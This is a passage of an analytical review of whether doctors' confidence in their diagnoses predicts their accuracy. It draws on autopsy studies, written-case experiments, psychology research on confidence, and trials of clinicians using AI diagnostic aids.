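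The findings are consistent if we distinguish between two questions. A doctor who says how sure she is that a patient died of pneumonia is judging the evidence for a disease she has in mind. If asked whether the autopsy will find anything unexpected, she has to estimate the chance of diseases she hasn't thought of, and she has little evidence about those.

In a second paper on the same 383 Swedish patients, *Clinical diagnostics*, Britton reports that autopsies seldom disproved a diagnosis of heart attack that doctors had considered fairly certain. But doctors had often missed heart attacks, especially in patients already known to have chronic disease of the heart's arteries. Checking only the doubtful diagnoses of heart attack would have been sensible, but it would have found none of the heart attacks recorded as something else. Britton often attributed the mistakes to doctors sticking to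 earlier diagnoses and overlooking new symptoms.

The choice of question can matter a lot. In a made-up example, doctors are certain about 100 patients and doubtful about another 100. Their diagnosis is wrong in 5 of the certain cases and 40 of the doubtful ones. Every patient also has a 15% chance of having some other serious disease that nobody suspected.

| What the researchers count as an error | Certain cases | Doubtful cases | AUROC |
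|---|---|---|---|
| The named diagnosis was wrong | 5% | 40% | 0.75 |
| The autopsy found an unsuspected disease | 15% | 15% | 0.50 |
| Either of these | 19% | 49% | 0.67 |

The doctors know the same amount in every row, so the differences come from what researchers count. Certainty will look like a good guide to researchers who count only wrong diagnoses, and useless to those who count only surprises. The panel at Celje seems to have counted both, which gives a result in between.

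Whether to request an autopsy is a separate judgement from how certain a diagnosis is. At the University of Bergen in Norway in 1975, doctors rated an autopsy as "essential" in only 45% of the cases they called uncertain, so they were evidently weighing more than their own doubt. The equal error rates in Edinburgh are therefore evidence against relying on doctors' requests to find mistakes, but much weaker evidence about their certainty.

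Summaries of this literature tend not to separate two uses of doctors' certainty: deciding whether to ask for an autopsy and choosing which diagnoses to re-examine. In *Autopsy Revelation*, Shojania (2004) writes that clinicians have "little to no ability" to predict which cases will produce diagnostic surprises. He cites Landefeld and colleagues and the second part of Cameron and McGoogan's study, whose first part describes a "fairly close relationship" between confidence and confirmation. Both statements can be true of the same 1,152 patients. Shojania was advising doctors on whether to ask for an autopsy, and he was right to warn them against trusting an impression of certainty for that decision. But the doctors' certainty would help a colleague choose which of 100 written diagnoses to re-examine.

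An expert's stated confidence in a recorded answer gives a checker some idea of whether that answer is wrong, but hardly any idea of what else the expert should have noticed. Finding omissions takes a separate search, and the cases where experts feel surest need it about as much as the rest.

### Certainty that rose without accuracy

Even a useful rating can change its meaning over time. *Death certification* compares 742 autopsies from 1975 with 833 from 1984. Doctors were significantly more certain of the underlying cause of death in the later year, almost entirely because they had become more certain about diseases of the heart and circulation. Their accuracy did not justify it, since they both missed these diseases and wrongly diagnosed them in large numbers in both years. As they grew more certain, they also lost interest in having an autopsy. (The 1975 sample is exactly the size of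 the Bergen series from that year, so the two are probably the same.)

In the clinic from the first section, doctors call 800 of 1,000 diagnoses certain, and 10% of those are wrong. They call the other 200 uncertain, and 30% of those are wrong. If such a shift led them to call half of the uncertain diagnoses certain, without getting any better at diagnosis, the error rate among certain diagnoses would rise only from 10% to 12%, which few people would notice. But if the clinic checks only uncertain diagnoses, it would now check 100 instead of 200 and find 30 of the 140 errors instead of 60, without anyone having decided to check less.

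Surgeons in the 1984 sample had also lost interest in autopsies, but their diagnoses agreed closely with the autopsy findings. A hospital that gave "certain" the same weight from a surgeon as from a physician with a heart patient would have checked too many of the surgeon's cases or too few of the physician's.

Comparisons between years are also weakened by changes in which patients get autopsies. Saracci's *Is necropsy a valid monitor of clinical diagnosis performance?* gives an example from a Boston hospital. Pathologists there found missed diagnoses that probably mattered to treatment in 8% of autopsies in 1960, 12% in 1970 and 11% in 1980, which suggests that doctors were getting slightly worse. Over the same period, the autopsy rate fell from 75% to 38%. If the patients without autopsies had no such errors, the rates among all deaths were 6%, 8.5% and 4.2%, and doctors were getting better.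 Nobody knows whether that assumption held, or held equally in all three years. The same doubt applies to the comparison of 1975 with 1984, although it affects the trend in accuracy more than the high error rates in each year.

### How patients come to have an autopsy

Shojania, Burton and colleagues report in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates* that hospitals with high autopsy rates find only somewhat fewer diagnostic errors than hospitals with low rates. Their examples are three intensive care units. A British unit that autopsied 8% of the patients who died found important missed diagnoses in 39% of autopsies, a French unit that autopsied 53% found them in 32%, and a Belgian unit that autopsied 93% found them in 26%. They argue that the difference would be far larger if only puzzling cases reached the pathologist, which is the reason doctors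 often give for dismissing autopsy studies.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how well doctors choose which patients to autopsy. If the true error rate in all three units was the Belgian 26%, the British unit's autopsies would have caught about 3 of the 26 errors per 100 deaths. They would have found 12% of the errors by examining 8% of the patients, one and a half times as many as a random audit of the same size would find.

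The researchers' own statistical model implies that doctors are better at choosing which deaths to autopsy. For an American general hospital in 1990, it predicts major errors in 26% of autopsies if 14% of the dead are autopsied, and in 10% if all of them are. Autopsies on 14% of the dead would then find 36% of the errors, 2.6 times as many as a random audit of the same size. Some of this may reflect differences between hospitals that perform many autopsies and hospitals that perform few, and the model has to extrapolate a long way to reach a rate of 100%. Still, the result fits poorly with the claim that doctors can't tell which autopsies will be informative. They seem to choose better than chance, but still miss most of the errors.

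As at Celje, choosing patients for autopsy because their diagnosis is in doubt raises the overall error rate, but doesn't by itself change the rate within each level of certainty. If doctors also choose the unusual cases among those they call certain, the difference in error rates between certain and doubtful cases looks smaller than it is.

The two Scottish studies fit that pattern. About 25% of the most certain diagnoses were wrong in South Lothian, where a quarter of the dead had autopsies, and 10% were wrong in Edinburgh, where nearly two-thirds had them. The comparison is loose because the Edinburgh patients came from selected units in one teaching hospital and the two studies may not have scored errors the same way.

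Britton's study is the least vulnerable to selection bias, since 96% of the patients had an autopsy. Confident diagnoses were wrong in 15% of the younger patients and 34% of the older ones, and less confident diagnoses were wrong more often. So selection can't fully explain confident errors, or the higher error rate among less confident diagnoses.

Families also influence whether an autopsy is done, and their reasons may have little to do with the diagnosis. In the Edinburgh study, the share of families who agreed ranged from 50% to 92% between units, and the researchers attributed this mainly to how staff approached relatives. *Autopsy of Adult Patients Deceased in an Academic Hospital* (2016) reports that doctors at a Rotterdam teaching hospital did not request an autopsy after 17% of 958 deaths. A doctor's certainty could therefore have prevented a request for at most about one in six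 patients there.

Selecting patients for autopsy by disease also distorts the results. Saracci imagines doctors who recognise 90% of cancers and correctly rule out cancer in 95% of the patients without it. If every patient with a clinical diagnosis of cancer has an autopsy but only a third of the others do, the doctors will appear to recognise 96% of cancers and to rule it out correctly only 87% of the time. Saracci recommends a moderate number of randomly drawn cases over a large number that somebody chose.

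### Deaths, definitions and mistaken autopsies

Even a random sample of patients who died would leave out those whom the same doctors diagnosed correctly and sent home. Cameron and McGoogan's study gives some information about this group because it included discharge diagnoses for patients who lived. From those data, Shojania and colleagues estimate that doctors recognised about 98% of cases of acute appendicitis, whereas an autopsy series alone would contain mainly the few cases that went badly.

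The review gives two error rates for the same 1,152 South Lothian autopsies, each based on a different definition of error. Major errors, meaning important missed diagnoses, occurred in 38% of cases. The rate was 22% when the reviewers counted only cases in which the clinical and autopsy diagnoses belonged to different broad categories of disease. Such a large difference within one set of patients is a good reason not to rank the hospitals in the table above by how trustworthy their doctors' certainty was. Comparing certain and doubtful cases within each hospital is safer because the same definition applied to both.

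At Leiden, pathologists remained unsure of the diagnosis after 9% of autopsies. Saracci shows that even rare mistakes by pathologists can distort estimates of doctors' accuracy when the disease is uncommon. In his example, 200 of 2,000 deaths are due to lung cancer, and doctors recognise 90% of these cases. If pathologists wrongly attribute 2% of the other deaths to lung cancer, the doctors appear to have recognised only 77%.

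Such mistakes would usually make certainty look less informative, because they would add false errors to both the certain and the doubtful groups. They can't have been common among the certain diagnoses at Leiden, though, since autopsies contradicted only 4% of them. Bias could also make certainty look more informative, because a pathologist who knows that the doctors were sure may be readier to agree with them. Saracci asks researchers to state what clinical information the pathologist had. In Britton's study, the clinicians who had made the diagnosis before the autopsy also settled the final one after it. They may have been reluctant to overrule themselves where they had felt surest, which would have made their confident diagnoses look more accurate than they were.

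### Newer evidence

All five comparisons in the table predate the routine use of modern scanning, so their error rates may not hold today. But errors persist, at least in intensive care. Marcoen, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit*, pooled 42 studies with 6,305 autopsies. They estimate that 19.3% of autopsies reveal a major missed diagnosis (95% interval 15.3% to 24%) and that 6.5% reveal one that might have changed treatment or survival (5% to 8.5%). The rate of these more serious errors did not change over time.

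Some of these errors came from lack of time rather than poor judgement. *Are Autopsy Findings Still Relevant to the Management of Critically Ill Patients* reports full agreement between doctors and pathologists in 79% of patients in an intensive care series. It also reports that in more than half of the discrepant cases, doctors could not have made the diagnosis in the time they had, despite appropriate tests. Asking the doctors how sure they were might have flagged some of those patients, but a second opinion would not have saved them.

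Marcoen and colleagues also found that units with higher autopsy rates had lower rates of discrepancy. They conclude that hospitals should use clinical judgement to decide who has an autopsy instead of examining everyone, which is nearly the opposite of what Shojania and colleagues concluded from similar data. The two groups disagree partly about what to count. Marcoen and colleagues count errors per autopsy, and selection does well on that measure. Per 100 deaths, however, the three units described earlier found about 3, 17 and 24 important errors, and the unit that examined nearly everybody found the most. A hospital that can afford only a few autopsies should probably let its doctors choose many of them, but a hospital that wants to know how often its doctors are wrong needs cases they would not have chosen.

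The pooled rates do not separate certain from uncertain diagnoses. A Dutch study of sudden deaths in children aged 2 to 18, *Autopsy in sudden unexplained death in youth* (van der Gugten, Wemeijer and colleagues, 2026), comes close to doing so. Two expert panels used the medical history, scans and early test results of 66 children to judge whether the cause of death was certain enough to do without an autopsy. The panels agreed that it was in 7 cases. A separate review using the autopsy and all later results confirmed the panels' diagnosis in all 7.

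Being right in all seven cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 41%. The panels were also specialists judging files after a death, not doctors treating a patient. The researchers do not report how often the panels' best guesses were right in the other 59 cases, so the seven successes cannot be compared with an error rate for doubtful cases.

The panels named a presumed cause of death for 60 of the 66 children but were sure enough to skip the autopsy for only 7. Five of those 7 had a bowel obstruction, for which imaging was the key evidence, and two had newly developed diabetes, found by chemical tests. The panels did not claim certainty in any of the 20 deaths from heart and circulatory disease or the 16 from infection.

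## Confidence and correctness on written test cases

Unlike autopsy studies, written cases can show how the same group of doctors rates an easy diagnosis and a hard one.

The best-known test of this kind is a 2013 study by Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues, who gave two easier and two harder cases to each of 118 general internists recruited from an online community of US physicians. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's medical institutions, describes one of each in an interview with the researchers. The easier case was a 60-year-old man with three weeks of cramping abdominal pain, weight loss, anaemia and hidden blood in his stool. The harder one was a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, aching joints and pain on raising his arms, but no swelling.

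The doctors received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before they saw the definitive results, they also listed any further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference books.

The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If a rating of 7.2 means a 72% chance of being right, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. That conversion is debatable, since a doctor may use 7 to mean "fairly sure" without having 70% in mind. But no plausible conversion makes such a small drop in confidence match a nearly tenfold drop in accuracy.

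More confident doctors also asked for fewer further tests. Singh told CRICO that physicians didn't seek help when they most needed it. That slightly overstates the result, because they asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases. Still, a hospital that waits for its doctors to ask for help is in effect using their confidence to decide which diagnoses to check.

### What the averages leave open

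Meyer and colleagues concluded that doctors' confidence may be relatively insensitive to accuracy and difficulty. This fairly describes the averages, but a checker has to choose which individual answers to check, and very different sets of answers could have produced the same averages.

The published averages don't determine the AUROC. If every doctor who was right gave a rating of 10, the wrong answers must have averaged 3.7 on the easier cases and 6.2 on the harder ones to match the published figures. The AUROC would then be 1, provided no wrong answer got a 10. If right and wrong answers to cases of the same difficulty instead had the same distribution of ratings, with a standard deviation of 2 points, confidence would help only because it was slightly lower on the harder cases. The AUROC over all four cases would then be about 0.57. The true value is probably between these two.

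The harder cases had too few right answers to show whether confidence tracks correctness. If all 118 doctors answered both, only about 14 of the 236 answers were right. An AUROC near 0.5 would then have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.16, and more after allowing for each doctor having answered twice. A checker would also have little use for a ranking when 94% of the answers are wrong, because nearly every check would find an error.

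The study also had only two harder cases. Recruiting more doctors would have given a more precise error rate for those two, but would not have provided more evidence about hard cases in general. When nearly everyone gets a case wrong and feels fairly sure, the case may be misleading as well as difficult, because a wrong answer looks right.

In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025) gave 252 people seven cases, each with a photograph and five possible diagnoses. Participants were slightly more confident about a case of facial paralysis than a case of shingles, although fewer diagnosed it correctly. Average confidence was 6.3 out of 10 for the paralysis, which 35% got right, and 6.1 for the shingles, which 54% got right. In facial paralysis the healthy side pulls the mouth towards itself, so a casual observer can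 mistake the healthy side for the paralysed one. Some participants recognised the paralysis but chose the wrong side. They had no particular reason to feel doubtful, so a checker who relied on their doubt would probably not have reviewed their answers.

### Whether doctors knew when they needed help

Charles Friedman and colleagues (2005) compared confidence and correctness answer by answer. They wrote up 36 hard cases in internal medicine and gave nine to each of 216 people: 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty physicians. Participants rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to seek help with the diagnosis, and the researchers treated a low likelihood as confidence. An answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on the participant's list.

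Friedman and colleagues summarised the match between confidence and correctness with kappa, a measure of how far two yes-or-no classifications agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which confidence and correctness agree, meaning the participant was either confident and right or doubtful and wrong. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the share that would agree if confidence and correctness were unrelated but each were as common as observed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study found a kappa of 0.314 for all participants together.

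*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) reports enough percentages to reconstruct the results for faculty and residents. The students' row in the table below also relies on the kappa published for students.

| Out of 100 diagnoses | Confident and right | Doubtful but right | Confident but wrong | Doubtful and wrong | Published kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
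| Faculty | 27 | 23 | 13 | 37 | 0.285 |
| Residents | 22 | 22 | 15 | 41 | 0.227 |
| Students | 10 | 16 | 6 | 68 | 0.349 |

Faculty were confident and right in 27% of cases and doubtful and wrong in 37%, so their confidence matched their correctness in 64%. They were confident in 40% of cases and right in 50%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, they would be confident and right in 20% of cases and doubtful and wrong in 30%, for 50% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.28, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

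The students' higher kappa doesn't mean they judged their own answers much better. Their confidence matched their correctness in 78% of cases, but because they were wrong about three-quarters of the time, a student who doubted every answer would have reached 74%. Kappa also depends on the cutoff researchers choose between confidence and doubt. Ben, from the first section, rates his confidence at 70% for all his right answers and 60% for all his wrong ones. His kappa is 1 if the cutoff is 65%, but 0 if it is 75%, because he then never counts as confident. His AUROC is 1 with either cutoff.

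The AUROC is more useful to a checker. On the rebuilt figures, it is about 0.64 for faculty, 0.62 for residents and 0.65 for students, all close to the 0.63 from the Celje autopsies. Faculty were wrong in 32% of the diagnoses they felt confident about and 62% of the ones they doubted. Checking only the doubted diagnoses, which made up 60% of the total, would have found 74% of faculty errors. This is about a quarter more than a random audit of the same size would find, but it would still miss 13 errors in every 100 diagnoses.

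Friedman wanted to know whether medical software should offer advice unprompted or wait until a doctor asks. He told Today's Hospitalist that always waiting was probably a mistake, because doctors can't be relied on to know when they are wrong. The figures support him, but they also show that the doctors' requests would have carried some information, which would be lost if the software ignored them.

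In this study, doctors doubted right answers more often than they felt sure of wrong ones. This doubt accounted for about 64% of the mismatches among faculty and 59% among residents. Meyer and colleagues instead found overconfidence, but much of the difference could come from how the two teams measured confidence and correctness. A doctor who put the true diagnosis third on her list and sensibly wanted help choosing would count as doubting a right answer. The cases also often omitted the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis. If the evidence justified only a 50% chance of being right, wanting help was reasonable even when the answer was correct.

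Doubt about correct diagnoses is also a problem. Friedman warned that advice can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Faculty doubted 60 of every 100 diagnoses they made, and anyone who reviewed those 60 would reopen 23 that were already right.

### Comparing answers and comparing people

More recent studies find that accuracy tends to rise with confidence, but some compare answers and others compare people, which affects how a checker can use the findings. Ali, Charde and colleagues (2025), in *Periodontal precision*, asked dentists and dental students in several Asian countries to classify four cases of gum disease under the system that European and American specialists introduced in 2017. Among the 314 who replied, average confidence correlated with average accuracy (r = 0.358), so differences in confidence accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy between participants.

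That correlation compares people with one another. A specialist might rate every answer 8 and be right 58% of the time, while a student rates every answer 4 and is right 25% of the time. A hospital could use their confidence to decide whose work to check first, but not to decide which of either person's answers to check. Participants' confidence varied little from case to case, although accuracy ranged from 16% to 43%.

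With only four cases, a participant's accuracy could take five values, from none right to all four. Much of the variation is therefore luck, and the true correlation between a person's confidence and skill is probably higher than 0.358. The study's accuracy rates by profession, from 25% for students to 58% for gum specialists, need more caution. Weighted by group size, they average 43.3%, exactly the score on the first case, whereas the average over all four cases was 26.3%, so they seem to describe only the first case. The correlation uses averages over all the cases, so this problem shouldn't affect it.

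Other comparisons between people have found weaker or less certain links. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, differences in average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy between internal medicine residents. *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) found correlations between 0.13 and 0.42 among Dutch general practitioners and trainees, none of them statistically significant. However, only 88 people, in three groups, completed the relevant parts of that experiment. A group of about 30 is so small that a correlation as large as the one among the dentists would go undetected roughly half the time.

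The residents in the study of diagnosis times also said they wanted to consult other resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong. The difference was not significant and corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.55. But they rated the cases they got wrong as clearly more complex and more effortful. They seem to have noticed difficulty that didn't lead them to ask for help, so a checker might learn more by asking how hard a case was than by waiting for a request.

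The oral cancer study is more useful for choosing between answers, because its statistical model adjusted for the case and the participant. Each extra point of confidence on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.265, so three extra points roughly doubled them. Someone with a 50% chance of being right at a confidence of 5 would have about a 67% chance at 8. That is a meaningful difference, but about a third of the answers at 8 would still be wrong.

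Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, largely avoided the problem of too few cases by showing each participant 50 photographs of skin conditions. Participants chose one of three diagnoses for each photograph and rated their confidence from 33%, the chance of guessing correctly, to 100%. The researchers calculated a gamma correlation for each person. To do this, they paired each right answer with each wrong answer and left out pairs with equal confidence ratings. They then took the share of remaining pairs in which the right answer had the higher rating and subtracted the share in which the wrong answer did.

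Gamma averaged 0.35 for board-certified dermatologists, 0.23 for residents and 0.07 for medical students, which means the right answer had the higher confidence in about 68%, 62% and 54% of these pairs. The dermatologists' result is close to the 69% at Celje, which was calculated in the same way. The students' result was not distinguishable from chance. Students were overconfident by 15 percentage points, compared with about 6 in the other two groups.

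Two features of the design bias these figures in opposite directions. The researchers required participants to vary their confidence ratings, which would exclude anyone like Ada, who gives the same rating every time. Excluding such people makes confidence look more informative. But with three options, people who don't know the answer guess correctly a third of the time, and these correct answers given with low confidence make confidence look less informative.

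Helm and colleagues also asked participants what they would do next. When dermatologists were less confident, they tended to order a test, consult a colleague or start treatment instead of doing nothing (gamma 0.53), but this link was weak among students (0.09). Friedman and colleagues measured confidence by how likely participants were to seek help, which may therefore be a better proxy for experienced doctors than for beginners. In 12% of the answers on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, participants both missed the diagnosis and recommended doing nothing, so they would have given nobody else a reason to check.

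### Confidence with help from AI

When a doctor who uses an AI system rates her confidence, the rating may reflect trust in the system as well as confidence in her own reasoning. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomised 68 students to solve three cases with either ordinary resources, such as web searches, or those resources plus ChatGPT-4o. The students with ChatGPT were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others.

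The students without ChatGPT were overconfident by 28 percentage points, but they were more often right when they were more confident. Each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.4. The students with ChatGPT were almost perfectly calibrated on average, with confidence 7 points below accuracy, but each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds by only 1.03. Their ratings were therefore almost no help in finding the remaining errors.

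Of the 23 wrong answers from students with ChatGPT, 16 concerned one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT usually gave juvenile idiopathic arthritis as its first choice for this case. Only one of the 34 students had made that diagnosis before using ChatGPT, and 13 made it afterwards. The test had only three cases, so one persuasive mistake can have a large effect on the result. The loss of information is also less certain when the same students are compared before and after using ChatGPT, because the interval for that comparison includes no change.

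Other experiments with AI help have also found that confidence can rise without becoming a better guide to errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not vary with whether the suggestion was correct. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists who reread mammograms with AI output changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from the second look.

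AI support doesn't always have this effect. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) tested 11 radiologists and an AI model, each with and without support from the other. Without support, the radiologists' high-confidence answers were right 15.5 percentage points more often than their low-confidence ones. With support, the gap grew to 33.3 points. This may be because the radiologists compared the model's reading with their own and became less sure when the two disagreed. A student who had little idea of the diagnosis before asking ChatGPT has less to compare its answer with.

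Doctors who judge their own ability well may also make better use of AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, a 2026 analysis of radiologists' judgements, found that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy improved more with AI.

### How far written cases can be trusted

The doctors in these studies had no patient to examine and faced no consequences for being wrong. Neither fact explains the main result from Meyer and colleagues, because both applied equally to the easier and the harder cases. The lack of consequences could have made doctors careless and raised or lowered all their confidence ratings, but it would not obviously have kept their ratings on the harder cases so close to those on the easier ones.

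Doctors' level of confidence on written cases is a less reliable guide to their level of confidence at work. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 licensed physicians ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2, and varied only what the physicians read about responsibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.15 in the control group, 0.38 among physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, and 0.04 among those who saw a reminder of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed. Accuracy was 59%, 50% and 72% respectively. If a few sentences about hypothetical liability can have these effects, real liability could presumably change confidence ratings too. A hospital should therefore test a threshold such as "check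 everything below 70%" on its own doctors before adopting it from a study of written cases.

Written cases also matter as a limitation because doctors don't have to decide what to ask a patient. In the simulated consultations in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), clinicians had to gather the information themselves. Primary care physicians' confidence in their notes did not predict how complete independent raters judged the notes to be, although the confidence of nurse practitioners and physician assistants matched the ratings better. A complete note can still contain a wrong diagnosis, but the result fits the autopsy evidence that doctors know little about what they have overlooked.

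The choice of cases is the biggest limit on what these studies can show. Friedman and colleagues wanted difficult cases, Meyer and colleagues made half of theirs very difficult, and van Sassen and colleagues took theirs from an insurer's files of diagnostic errors. One well-documented case is enough to show that doctors can be confident and wrong, but these cases can't show how often that happens in ordinary practice, where most patients have more familiar problems. They probably also exaggerate overconfidence, because psychologists find that it is usually greatest on hard questions.

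A test made up only of difficult cases may also make confidence look less useful than it would be at work, because it can't show whether doctors are more confident about routine cases. A doctor who can't tell which of her answers to nine obscure cases are right may still know that she is more likely to be wrong about an obscure case than a routine one.

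## Why confidence and accuracy separate, and what brings them closer

In the autopsy studies and on written cases, doctors tended to be more confident when they were right, but only modestly, and they were hardly less confident on some very hard cases. The possible explanations suggest different remedies. For example, a hospital can tell doctors about mistakes they never heard of, but it can do less about a case that misleads almost everyone.

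### How well the story holds together

Most psychologists who study confidence think that people judge whether an answer is right indirectly, from clues such as how quickly it came to mind and how much of what they know agrees with it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman argues that people feel confident when the information they have makes a good story, even if they have very little of it. A doctor who knows of three symptoms that all suggest pneumonia may therefore feel surer than a colleague who examined the same patient more thoroughly and found two things that don't fit.

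*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) describes several experiments that support this kind of account. In one, people who had seen an answer before a quiz recalled it faster and were more confident in it. In another, people studied sentences that invite a false memory. For example, if a sentence says that an absent-minded professor didn't have his car keys, people tend to remember that he forgot them, which makes a better story. In a recognition test with misleading sentences of this kind, average confidence was 5.8 out of 7 for wrong answers and 5.0 for right ones. With ordinary sentences, it was 4.8 for wrong answers and 5.4 for right ones.

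This explanation is limited because the right diagnosis tends to account for more of the findings than a wrong one does, and quick answers are more often right. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, cite an experiment in which students got 66% of general-knowledge questions right when they answered at once, but only 4% of those they put off and revised. Coherence therefore explains why confidence is informative at all, but it doesn't predict when confidence will mislead. It also helps explain why certainty was such a poor guide to unsuspected diseases at autopsy, since a coherent explanation can still leave something out.

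### Knowing enough to notice a mistake

A doctor who has never learned how a rare disease presents can't diagnose it or notice that she has missed it. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning made this argument famous in 1999. In their tests of humour, grammar and logic, people in the lowest-scoring quarter were on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd.

The radiologist E. James Potchen tested 95 radiologists on chest X-rays. The least accurate readers were more confident than the most accurate ones, so choosing among them by confidence would have worked badly for a hospital.

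But Potchen's result compares radiologists with each other, so we can't tell from it whether each radiologist was surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones. Suppose Carla and Dan each read 100 X-rays. Carla gets 90 right and rates her confidence at 70% when she is right and 50% when she is wrong. Dan gets only 70 right, but he rates his confidence at 95% when he is right and 80% when he is wrong. Dan is less accurate and more confident than Carla, but both have an AUROC of 1 because each of them is always more confident when right than when wrong.

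A checker could easily waste that information. If she pools all 200 readings and checks the 40 with the lowest confidence, she finds Carla's 10 errors but none of Dan's 30, and the other 30 readings she checks are Carla's correct ones. A random audit of 40 readings would find 8 errors. If she instead checks the 20 least confident readings from each person, she finds 30. The AUROC for the pooled readings is only 0.58 because Dan was more confident in his errors than Carla was in her correct readings. When experts use the confidence scale differently, it's better to rank each expert's answers separately.

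Other comparisons between people found the opposite of Potchen's. In *Family medicine residents’ skill levels in emergency chest X-ray interpretation*, more confident doctors also scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). That sample ranged from interns to trainee radiologists, and the trainee radiologists were by far the most confident, at 88% compared with 64% for the family medicine residents. Everyone in Potchen's group was already a radiologist. Confidence may depend on training when people's training differs widely, and more on temperament when their training is similar.

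Comparisons of how well people rank their own answers provide better evidence for the knowledge explanation. In the dermatology study in the previous section, confidence was the best guide to errors among specialists and the worst among students. But both the more and the less knowledgeable half of the students in Koriat's quiz tended to be surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones on the questions that fooled most people.

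Cassam (2017), in *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge*, doubts some writers' hope that doctors who learn about overconfidence will correct for it. He thinks overconfidence is "stealthy", or hard to detect in oneself, because someone who is too sure of her judgement is also likely to be too sure that she isn't overconfident. Even doctors who recognise the trait may be unable to change it. This is an argument against relying on introspection, but it doesn't apply to a colleague who has the doctor's past answers and knows which were right.

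### Mistakes that nobody reports back

Doctors often don't find out how a case ended. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway or go to another hospital, and few of those who die have an autopsy. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) argues that doctors tend to assume they were right when they hear nothing more, and so come to overestimate how often they are right. If so, much of their overconfidence comes from how hospitals are organised, which gives more hope of reducing it than if it came from doctors' characters.

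It fits calibration better than discrimination, though. A doctor who learns that 15% of her diagnoses are wrong can lower her confidence to match, but she still won't know which 15%. Diagnostic Imaging's *Some radiologists overestimate mammography skills* reports a survey of 174 American radiologists whose actual results the researchers could look up. Most of them accurately estimated how many cancers they detected, although the researchers concluded that radiologists' confidence in their skill can exceed their performance. Even a perfect estimate of how many cancers she detects would not help a radiologist decide which mammogram to show a colleague.

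### Questions that fool most people

Koriat argues that people are more confident in an answer when more people would give it, whether or not it is right. On this account, confidence usually appears to track accuracy because the popular answer to most questions is correct, but it misleads when the popular answer is wrong.

To separate popularity from correctness, he gave 41 University of Haifa students 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, and deliberately included many likely to mislead. After each answer, the students rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. He sorted the questions by whether a clear majority (at least 28 students) chose the right or the wrong answer. The last column gives the gamma correlation, the measure used in the dermatology study. It is negative when wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

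| Questions | Number | Answers right | Average confidence | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students were right | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | 0.04 |
| Most students were wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

(The article prints the first row's two percentages the other way round, but only this order fits its description of the students as underconfident and its other totals.)

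Excluding ties, right answers were given with more confidence than wrong ones in about 74% of pairs for the first group of questions, but in only 38% for the last group, the misleading questions. Checking the least confident answers to the misleading questions would therefore have found fewer errors than checking answers at random. Students who think Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, are typically surer of their answer than those who correctly choose Canberra.

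The students did not know what the others had answered, so something in their own thinking must have tracked popularity. It may have been speed, because they gave popular answers faster, including the popular wrong ones, and were more confident in fast answers of every kind. Koriat had seen a similar effect in 1975, when he asked people to match foreign words with English ones, such as "chou" and "mei" with "beautiful" and "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 54% for pure guesses to 66% for the answers they were most confident in, even in languages they had never heard of. When he later added words whose sound suggests the wrong meaning to most people, they were more confident in their wrong answers.

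It is unclear how often this happens in medicine. In the quiz, the 13 misleading questions were 12% of the total and produced about 23% of the errors, but Koriat had sought out such questions. A diagnosis also has many possible wrong answers, while each quiz question had only one. That difference may matter less than it seems, because a related effect appeared in his earlier memory experiment even for questions that brought various wrong answers to mind.

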